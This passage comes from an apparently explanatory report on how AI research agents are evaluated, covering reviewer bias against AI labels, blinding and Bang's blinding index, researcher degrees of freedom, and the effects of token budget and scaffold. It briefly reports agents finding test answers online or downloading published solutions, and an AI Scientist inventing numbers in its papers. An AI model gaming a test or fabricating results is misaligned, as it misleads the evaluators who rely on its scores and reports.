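| 0.5 | 26% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 77% |

The human experiments suggest a penalty of 0.25 levels for the label, which adds about five percentage points to the chance that at least one paper deserved acceptance. Nobody has measured the effect of a competing answer on the same scale. If it were as large as the label effect and the two added up, the chance would be 33%. The chance exceeds 50% only if the penalty is more than one level. As before, these figures are probably too high.

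Bias alone is unlikely to have produced the two rejections, but it makes the exact scores less trustworthy. The scores support the rejection of the TabPFN paper more strongly than the other rejection, although the TabPFN paper's evaluator also had the more obvious reason to dislike the conclusion.

The agents' own AI referees would also have rejected both papers, mostly with a "weak reject". But a verdict from an AI referee means little unless we know how strict that referee usually is. Leysen and colleagues found that strictness varied widely on the same 150 papers. When the papers came with a statement that the authors had used no AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of them a weak accept or better, compared with 17% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The referees in the two main runs were also Claude models, though an earlier version with different instructions. If they were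 as strict as Haiku, they would have rejected nearly all of the real conference submissions as well.

A quarter of a level matters much more for a paper near the acceptance cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which a single AI reviewer rates all the papers and the best 27.4% get in. They then took one accepted paper at a time and added a disclosure that an agent had done the research. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the disclosure led to the rejection of 8 to 18 more of every 100 accepted papers than a second review without it. As agents improve and more of their papers score 3 or 4 instead of 1 or 2, unblinded grading will therefore become a more serious weakness of shadow evaluations than it was in this one.

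## Can evaluators be kept from knowing who did the work?

An evaluator who doesn't know that an AI wrote a paper can't mark it down for that reason. But deleting the author's name is rarely enough, because the style, the length and even the occasion can reveal who wrote it.

### How researchers hide the source

To blind a study, researchers remove names, acknowledgements and file details. They also match format and length, and rewrite all the texts in one style, because AI models have recognisable habits such as bullet points and stock openings. Finally, they mix AI and human work in random order. Otherwise, an evaluator who knows that the study is about AI and receives a single paper will know that AI wrote it, however well the researchers disguised the prose.

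The same approach works for things other than papers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models with industry experts on tasks from ordinary jobs, such as preparing accounts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses those tasks and describes its scoring as blinded. It uses software to extract the content of each spreadsheet or presentation, leaving out identifying details. An AI judge then compares the AI's version with the expert's, and the order of the two versions alternates.

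### Research ideas before and after the experiments

One of the most careful blinded comparisons tested a model from 2024, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research idea each, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a matching set on the same topics. The researchers and the agent filled in the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every idea in one style, and Si checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test after the rewriting, experts were right 50% of the time when they tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones, no better than guessing.

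A pool of 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI. Each reviewer received at least one idea of each kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, did not differ significantly.

Blinding did not remove differences in length. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so a reviewer could have used length to guess the source, or been impressed by the extra detail. Blinding also did not control how strong the human ideas were. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their own past ones.

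In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first study, 19 by humans and 24 by the AI. The researchers didn't know where their idea came from. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, and 58 blinded reviewers graded the results.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
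|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Labels can't explain this, since neither group of reviewers was told whether an idea came from a human or an AI. The main difference was that the second group could see the results of trying each idea.

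Luck probably explains part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas started with an average of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study, while the 19 human ideas started slightly below the human average. Unusually high or low scores tend to move toward the average when ideas are scored again. This could account for up to 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on effectiveness.

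The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but whether their lead is statistically significant depends on what counts as a case. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the lead is significant on everything except novelty. But each project had four or five reviews, and when each idea counts as one case, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues report both analyses and accept that the study was too small to confirm the difference they predicted.

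Reviewers can misjudge work even when they don't know who did it. Those who saw only a plan overrated the AI's ideas, and hiding the source could not correct that. The two-paper test by Kirgis and colleagues did better because its evaluators saw finished work.

### AI and human peer reviews

Two recent studies blinded comparisons of peer reviews instead of papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared 134 pairs of reviews, each in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won in 132 pairs,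 and in the other two the choice depended on the order.

An AI judge may favor AI prose even when nobody tells it who wrote each review. King and Worthington therefore also tested human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage, both in this test and among reviews of similar length.

Three former journal editors also judged a sample, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Turner writes that the editors did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI. This strengthens the design, because people with no reason to suspect an AI are less likely to look for one. However, Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes the sample as ten randomly selected pairs. If all three editors saw the same ten, their 30 judgements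 cover only ten cases.

A more serious problem is that the editors had not read the manuscripts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that they therefore could not judge the reviews' scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects objections from other critics, who add that the editors were probably not experts in the papers' fields. An evaluator who can't check a review against the paper has to judge it by how thorough and well organised it looks, and AI models are good at producing text that looks thorough.

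King and Worthington partly address this problem with a separate audit that checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. About 5% of the assessments of AI claims (57 of 1,039) recorded an error, compared with 16% of those of human claims (152 of 956). This result depends less on blinding because good style can't make a false claim match the manuscript. But the claims in a review can all be correct even if it misses the paper's main weakness.

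The other study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), disguised the reviews more carefully. It compared 77 human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal with 41 AI-generated reviews of the same manuscripts. Two investigators rewrote all 118 by hand in a single template, removing bullet points, breaking up overly systematic lists and rephrasing formulaic openings. Two experienced editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-generated, then scored each one on seven criteria. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4.

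The investigators who rewrote the reviews knew which ones came from the AI, so they could have unintentionally improved one group more than the other. Zancanaro and colleagues also admit that the editors may still have recognised the AI reviews, and they expect that this would have favoured the AI because it was new. Most of the experiments on label effects found a penalty for the AI label, so they give no reason to be confident of that.

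The study's main measure avoided this problem because nobody had to grade the reviews. It was whether each review's recommendation matched the journal's final decision. The AI matched the decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts, and the majority of the human reviewers matched it for 71.9% of those without a tied vote. The comparison was not quite fair, because the journal's editors would normally have read the human reviews before deciding.

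### Do evaluators recognise AI work anyway?

Some experienced readers don't recognize AI-generated work. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Research Plans*, Dam and Glomann (2025) showed eight experienced researchers two research plans, one by ChatGPT and one by Google's Gemini, and presented both as their own team's work. Only one researcher voiced a suspicion before learning the truth, and that researcher thought a section written by Gemini sounded like ChatGPT. Six were surprised to learn that AI had written the plans. Once the researchers knew, they began to attribute the plans' lack of coherence to AI.

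That study used models from 2024, and many readers have had much more practice since, which seems to matter a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to sort 300 articles into human-written and AI-generated ones. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong on only one article. Machine-learning researchers who grade AI papers are likely to have similar experience, so many of them will probably guess correctly if a study only removes names.

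Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) is less informative about whether evaluators can be kept from knowing who did the work than its title suggests. In the experiment, 21 people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help, 12 of them after reading a warning that an AI detector would scan their text. Then 251 judges saw 1,999 pairs of texts, each pairing a warned writer with an unwarned one, and picked the text "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time.

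The 54% measures how often a warning made a text seem more human. It does not show that people can spot an AI slightly more often than chance, because there was no right answer. Both writers in each pair had the same chatbot, and most of them submitted its text almost unchanged. The judges did not know this.

Even that small effect is doubtful. Tabach calculates a p-value of 0.0002 by treating all 1,999 choices as independent, but they concern only 21 writers, each of whom appeared in about 190 comparisons. If choices involving the same writer had a correlation of even 0.02, the result would no longer be significant. A couple of writers who happened to sound natural could have produced the effect.

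### Testing whether the blinding worked

Since nobody can be sure in advance that a disguise will work, researchers can check it with a *guess test*. After grading, each evaluator says whether an AI or a human did the work, or answers "don't know". Medical researchers do the same with patients and doctors in drug trials, and Bang, Ni and Davis proposed a simple way to score the answers in 2004. *Bang's blinding index* is

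$$\text{BI} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all evaluators}}.$$

A blinding index can be calculated by subtracting the share of evaluators who guess wrong about who did the work from the share who guess right. It is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. Suppose 30 people evaluate papers written by an AI, and 21 guess right, 6 guess wrong and 3 don't know. The index is (21 − 6)/30, or 0.5. We would expect this result if half of the evaluators had recognised the AI and the rest had no idea. Those 15 would all answer correctly, and the other 15 would split into 6 right, 6 wrong and 3 undecided. With only 30 evaluators, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the blinding clearly failed to some extent, but the study is too small to show how much.

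Researchers calculate the index separately for the human papers, because a high value for AI papers can mean either that evaluators recognize AI work or that they say "AI" about most papers. Suppose another 30 people each evaluate a human paper, and 9 correctly say "human", 18 say "AI" and 3 don't know. Their index is −0.3. The evaluators then said "AI" about 21 of the AI papers and 18 of the human ones, so they suspected most papers of both kinds and could hardly tell them apart. If the index for the human papers were also 0.5, it would mean the evaluators could often tell who did the work.

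If evaluators suspect AI involvement in everything they read, they score both the human and the AI work lower, and the effect mostly cancels out in a comparison. If they recognize the AI's work, they lower only its scores. The readers in the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues were closer to general suspicion, since they suspected AI involvement even in abstracts written before ChatGPT existed.

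If evaluators have to guess before grading whether a paper is by an AI, they will look for signs of AI while they read. If they guess afterwards, they may base the guess on their verdict and attribute bad papers to AI. A high index could then reflect the poor quality of the AI's papers rather than a recognisable style. Asking afterwards is still better, provided evaluators also give a reason for their guess. The reason shows whether they recognised the style, for example from stock phrases, or inferred the source from the quality, for example from a weak experiment.

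A guess test is of little use in a very small study, because two evaluators guessing at random have a one in four chance of both being right.

### What blinding costs

Rewriting can remove faults that an evaluator should see. Both reviews in the two-paper test criticised the writing. If Kirgis and colleagues had rewritten the papers in the clear style of a good human paper, they would have hidden one of the agents' weaknesses. They could have had a separate evaluator grade the clarity of the original text, but that evaluator could more easily have told who wrote it.

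Other differences, such as the personas paper's missing charts and short reference list, can't be hidden without doing some of the agent's work for it. An evaluator might recognise an AI from them, but they are also reasons to give the paper a lower score. In open-world evaluations, blinding is impossible because the evaluators read the agent's logs.

The main drawback of blinding is often that it excludes the best-informed evaluators. David Africa and Viet Nguyen could not have graded the agents' papers blind, because they knew the questions and would have recognised their own teams' papers. Nguyen noticed that the detector the agent proposed already existed. Blind graders would have had to be people who had not worked on these questions, and they might have missed this.

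### When an unblinded expert is the better choice

A rough calculation shows when it is worth accepting some bias to get more knowledge. Suppose that a blinded outsider's scores have a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of 0.3, as the 2014 NeurIPS committees implied for ordinary reviews. The random part of each score then has a variance of 0.70. Suppose also that an original author's review has a reliability of 0.56, enough to match three ordinary reviews, which leaves a random variance of about 0.24. The author also has a constant bias of $b$ points. When either of them grades $n$ papers, the expected squared error of the average score is

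$$\frac{0.24}{n} + b^2 \ \text{ for the author}, \qquad \frac{0.70}{n} \ \text{ for the outsider}.$$

The author's average is more accurate than the outsider's as long as $b^2$ is less than $0.46/n$, where $b$ is the author's bias in points and $n$ is the number of papers. If the bias is a quarter of a point, about the size of the label effect for literary texts, the author is more accurate for up to seven papers and the outsider is more accurate beyond that. If the author's own answer to the question doubles the bias to half a point, the author is more accurate only for a single paper.

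By this estimate, using unblinded authors for two papers was a reasonable but close decision. Three blinded outsiders per paper would have matched the authors' precision without their bias, provided the outsiders made independent mistakes. If none of them knows the earlier literature, they will all overrate the same unoriginal method, and averaging their scores won't correct the error.

Blinding also matters more for Nguyen's view of how important the paper was than for reasons others can check, such as his point about the published methods.

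An unblinded verdict can be convincing because the evaluators knew who did the work, if the verdict goes against the bias one would expect. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the organisers added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Prejudice against AI can't explain that preference, but other factors might. The survey was optional, and Li points out that authors did not have to answer the AI's criticisms point by point, as they often must with a journal's reviewers.

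The two rejections in the two-paper test are what one would expect from evaluators biased against AI, so they are weaker evidence than the same scores from equally knowledgeable blinded graders. If Africa or Nguyen had accepted an agent's paper on his own question, knowing that an AI had written it, few people would have attributed the acceptance to bias.

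## How much do experimenters' choices and expectations move the result?

Even when the evaluators are blinded, the experimenters decide much of the result. Before anyone grades a paper, they have picked the question, the model and the budget, and decided when the agent was finished. Several options are usually defensible at each step, and they tend to push the measured ability up or down:

| Choice | Tends to raise measured ability | Tends to lower it |
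|---|---|---|
| Cases | Questions with a clear, checkable answer | Questions picked because earlier models failed on them |
| Model | The newest and strongest | An older or cheaper one |
| Scaffold | One tuned to the model and the task | A general one, or one with bugs |
| Budget | So large that more would not help | A limit that cuts off long tasks |
| Number of attempts | Several, counting the best | One |
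| Permitted help | People fix technical problems | Any help counts as a failure |
| Stopping point | More time if the work is still weak | The first finished draft |
| Standard for success | A workshop paper, or partial credit | Acceptance at a main conference |
| Reading of logs | Failures put down to technical faults | Successes put down to shortcuts |

With only two options for each of these nine choices, experimenters could run 512 different studies of the same question. Most of the options can be chosen honestly. There are good reasons to choose from the middle column to find out the most an agent can do, and from the right column to find out what an ordinary user would get. Problems arise when experimenters choose after seeing results, or when readers take the result of one combination as a fact about AI in general.

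### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn named these choices *researcher degrees of freedom* in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). To show how much such choices can affect a result, they ran a real experiment and reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.04). They got this absurd result by measuring many things, checking the data as it came in, leaving out a third group and adjusting for the age of each student's father.

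They also simulated experiments on treatments that do nothing. A test at the usual 5% threshold should find an effect in 5% of these experiments. Each of four options raised that rate on its own. It was 9.5% when researchers could choose between two related outcome measures, 7.7% when they could add ten more people per group after a disappointing result, 11.7% when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three groups. With all four options, it was 60.7%.

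False findings add up over repeated tests just as acceptances do over repeated submissions. If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false finding in five independent tests at the 5% threshold is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

A team that compares two equally good scaffolds on five unrelated benchmarks has almost a one in four chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level. If the team instead tests a single growing set of results five times, the chance falls to about 14%, because each test reuses the earlier data.

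Gelman and Loken pointed out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that researchers' choices can bias a result even if they run only one analysis, as long as they would have chosen a different one had the data come out differently. Suppose a scaffold crashes halfway through a run and the team restarts the agent. The team counts the run if the agent then succeeds, but if it fails, a team that expected success may blame the crash and discard the run. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but if the team discards half of all failures this way, an agent that succeeds half the time will appear to succeed 67% of the time.

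Honest analysts with no preferred answer can also disagree widely. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained the differences. AI experimenters have more choices than these teams did, because they decide which data to produce as well as how to analyse it.

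### How much the budget matters

An *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability a study measures and what the same model could do with better support. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured one part of it. They gave models much larger budgets of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, than published tests usually allow:

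| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

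The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on that test and Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but that comparison starts from 1 million tokens. So experimenters can make the elicitation gap look large or small by choosing the starting budget.

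A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, because the agent runs out of tokens before it can finish them. On the institute's hacking tests, one model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about four hours when it had 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so progress over the past year looked slower with the small budget than with the large one.

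McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit multiple answers and counted a run as a success if any of them was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model was told after each try whether it was right, and 9.3 when it was not. People working on real research problems rarely have someone who already knows the answer to check each try, so the 25.2-point gain partly reflects this feedback.

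A higher reasoning setting does not always raise a model's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, the expected count would be 18 or a little more. The result suggests that extra reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models, but it is weak evidence that extra reasoning lowered their accuracy.

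### How much the scaffold matters

The same leaderboard study compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a test of repairing software. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so an experimenter who uses a single scaffold for every model favours one company's models.

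Other studies report similar or larger gaps. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an older and larger gap, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a coding benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models in five scaffolds on two versions of a set of office tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was typically 8.6 points and at most 15.4.

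Some of the score gaps between scaffolds are luck. Even if five scaffolds are equally good, the highest of their noisy scores will be on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the lowest. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example with 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by four tasks, but repeating another model's run with nothing changed moved its score by two.

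Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made this comparison on a larger scale. They ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. Switching the scaffold typically changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hard tasks, and so did repeating the run in the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best, but some models did noticeably better in one than in another. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit, but beat one of them by 14 points with another model.

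Liu and Han compared three mature products, whereas the largest gaps elsewhere often involve a crude or poorly connected scaffold. They cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. So a team that uses a well-tested scaffold will probably lose little on average, but it can't rule out a bad match with its model. A mismatch between OpenClaw and Claude caused the crashes in the two-paper test. All these measurements come from tasks that take minutes or hours, and a scaffold may matter more when an agent has to manage its own work for six days.

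Adding more tasks does not solve this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data and estimated how consistently its benchmarks would rank the same contestants on new tasks. Reliability was excellent for particular pairs of a model and a scaffold, at 0.935 to 0.994. For models compared across scaffolds, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. Most benchmarks had used only two or three scaffolds, and extra tasks cannot show how a model would do in a different one. Similarly, if we tested Claude on a hundred more research questions in OpenClaw, we would learn a lot about how it performs in that scaffold but less about its capability in general.

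### Which logs get a second look

Experimenters who read the logs often find that a score is wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a hacking test on which researchers raised performance by 10% by installing missing software packages. In another test, agents found the exact answers online. In the leaderboard study, agents ran into a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks. A scaffold that came with a customer-service benchmark contained some of the test's examples, so the team threw out the scaffold's results after paying for the runs. Liu and Han discarded early runs because two families of models had downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts.

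Correcting errors in individual runs improves a study, but it can bias the result if experimenters check only the results they dislike. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed, but five of the successes relied on a leaked answer and five of the failures would have succeeded if a tool hadn't broken. A team that investigates only failures will report 55 successes, and a team that investigates only successes will report 45. Both teams have corrected real errors, but a team that checked every run would have reported 50.

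Readers often cannot tell what choices the experimenters made. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text reported the test date, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

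The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best available one. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of model ability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model included in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

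### A study that disclosed its changes

Fujimura (2026) is unusually open about such choices in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. In the study, an AI agent chose its own research question, did the work on a laptop and wrote a finished paper five times in a row, without research advice from a person. Two outside AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, rated the papers at or near workshop level.

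These runs followed 13 development runs, after which Fujimura kept revising the instructions. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent mostly proposed questions about computer systems and AI tools. After Fujimura removed the field and added a hint about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 proposals were about society or the environment. The experimenter strongly influenced the kind of question the agent chose.

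Fujimura then ran a pilot, froze the system and preregistered five more runs, with the pilot not to be counted. After seeing the results of three of them, Fujimura changed the plan to count the pilot and cancel the last run. Gemini first reviewed the papers as plain text files. After seeing those results, Fujimura decided to have both models review the PDFs and to make the PDF reviews the main result.

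The study gives every score, so readers can check how including the pilot affected the averages. Gemini gave the five papers an average of 5.4 out of ten, and Muse gave them 4.1. Without the pilot, the averages would have been 5.5 and 4.25, so including it made the system look slightly worse. The cancelled run is harder to assess, since it might have failed. But by the method used earlier for small samples, four successes out of four are compatible with any success rate above 47%, and five out of five with any rate above 55%, so going from four successes to five makes little difference.

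The standard for success matters far more. All ten of Gemini's reviews predicted acceptance at a workshop, as did three of Muse's ten, with the other seven "borderline". No review from either model predicted acceptance to the main track of a leading conference. Experimenters can therefore report the same five papers as a success or a failure, depending on the standard they choose.

### What experimenters expect

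An experimenter's expectations can affect a result even when the rules stay the same. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Rosenthal and Fode gave 12 psychology students five rats each. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them, but they had handed out ordinary rats at random. Over five days, the "bright" rats averaged 2.3 correct choices a day in ten tries, and the "dull" ones 1.5. The "dull" rats refused to leave the starting point 29% of the time, compared with 11% for the "bright" ones. Students with "bright" rats also reported handling them more, and more gently.

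Twelve students is a small sample, and Rosenthal himself hoped to show that expectations matter. In 1968, Barber and Silver reviewed 31 studies of the effect and argued that most had not clearly demonstrated it. Ten years later, Rosenthal and Rubin collected 345 studies and found far more significant results than chance would produce. The effect is probably real in some settings, but its size varies a lot.

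Experimenters' expectations can affect the result of an AI study through elicitation, the work of getting an agent to perform at its best. Experimenters who expect the agent to succeed will treat a failure as a bug, rewrite the instructions and try again, while those who expect it to fail may write up the first failure.

Other evidence comes from studies whose researchers or sponsors had a stake in the result. Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses of psychotherapy research and found that studies tended to favour the therapy the researchers preferred, with a correlation of about 0.26. Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed drug and device studies and found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than others.

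In 2006, Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded trials. The results contradicted each other, as the paper's title shows: *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers simply prefer therapies that work and companies pay for trials of their most promising drugs. A sponsor can get a favorable result without faking data, by choosing a poor dose of the rival drug or an outcome that suits its own. Standard checks of quality often miss such choices, and Lundh and colleagues found that company trials did no worse than others on most of these checks.

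AI companies have similar opportunities and motives. They benefit from high scores on coding and research, but may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score could delay a release. Liu and Han mention a company that advertised a 2.4-point advantage for its own scaffold, although repeating a run can change a score by more than that. People who have publicly predicted that AI will soon take over research, or that it won't, also have a reputation to protect. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed such a position, and their finding agreed with it. Neither that agreement nor a company's good result for its own model proves bias, but readers should ask the same questions about both.

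Gringras and Salahshoor ran a preregistered test of whether papers with negative conclusions about AI use models further behind the best available, as one might expect if sceptics pick weak models to show that AI fails. The test did not confirm this pattern. However, it covered only the choice of model, and sceptics could also use a small budget or a poor scaffold.

### Two accounts of the first AI Scientist

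The Japanese company Sakana AI released the first version of its AI Scientist in 2024. The company said the system could run the whole research cycle "without any human intervention except for initial preparation", at about $15 per paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* and had a much lower opinion of its research. The system is now long out of date, but the dispute shows how differently developers and outsiders can describe the same system.

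In the independent test, 5 of 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. An experiment meant to save energy used more computing power. The system labelled well-known techniques as new, and several papers contained invented numbers. The typical paper cited only five works, and one section still had the placeholder text "Conclusions Here".

Beel and colleagues made several choices that may have lowered the result. They used GPT-4o, although Sakana's system also supported several Claude models. Sakana had optimised the setup for deep learning on graphics processors, but the team tested it with a simple film recommendation algorithm on ordinary processors. A third-year bachelor's student did the setup and the coding. All 12 experiments also built on the same starting code, so they are far from independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 19%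 to 68%.

A better setup might have reduced the coding errors, but it is less likely to have stopped the system from leaving placeholder text in a paper or failing to recognise a standard technique. Beel and colleagues were also not simply hostile to the system. They called it "a significant leap forward", and their cost estimate of $6 to $15 per paper agrees with the company's figure.

Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "initial preparation". Users had to supply a research goal, working code for a first experiment in a special format, a script for the charts and some example ideas. Beel and colleagues concluded that needing this material significantly limited the system's autonomy, while Sakana treated supplying it as a step before the research began. Nobody had settled beforehand how much preparation was allowed, so the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about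 whether the system did research on its own.

### Can anyone run an open-ended test without bias?

Kirgis and colleagues say no, and in one sense they are right, because people, not calculations, have to decide which questions matter and how good an answer must be. But people have to make those decisions for benchmarks too. A program scored nearly all the tests in which changing the budget or scaffold moved results by ten points or more, but the scoring was objective only after people had made the other choices.

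The more important difference is how much work it takes to try another choice. Anyone who suspects that a scaffold lowered a model's benchmark score can rerun the model with a different scaffold within days. In the two-paper test, trying a different choice meant another week of work by an agent and another long expert review. It's therefore much harder to find out how biased an open-ended test is, though it may be no more biased than a benchmark.

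Open-ended tests may also differ in how biased they are. Experimenters can avoid some of the worst problems with little effort, for example by deciding before a run which crashes will excuse a failure. Disclosing their views helps less, because a reader who knows that a team is sceptical will be more careful but can't tell whether to add half a point to the agents' scores or nothing.

Kirgis and colleagues also recommend that people with different expectations run such tests, within a team and in rival teams. Rival teams are probably more useful, because they would make their own choices about the scaffold, the budget and the help. The 29 analyses of the football data showed how much a result could vary, which no single team could have learned by examining its own work. If a team that expected success gave an agent the same question and also got a rejection, it would be hard to blame the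 first rejection on the sceptics' choices. It may be too late to try this with the personas question, because the original paper is now public and a new agent could look up the answer.

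## Do larger and later studies agree with the small ones?

Other teams have tested whether AI agents can do machine-learning research, some with many more papers than the two-paper test and some with newer models. Most found that the agents fell short. They are unlikely to have all been wrong by chance, but they could all be wrong if they made the same mistakes.

### Other tests of AI research

One of the largest of these tests is ResearchArena, from May 2026. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents do research in 13 fields of computer science, from compiler optimization to computer vision. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (in Claude Code), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (in Codex) and Moonshot's K2.5 (in Kimi Code). Each made three attempts per field, choosing its own question, running the experiments and writing the paper. Zhang and colleagues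 judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue.

Two rejections put the upper limit on an agent's success rate at 78%, by the method used earlier for consecutive failures. Claude Code's upper limit is 7% if its 39 papers count as separate cases, and 21% if only the 13 fields count. The right figure is probably between the two, because the agent picked its own question for each paper but may have brought the same habits to every paper in a field.

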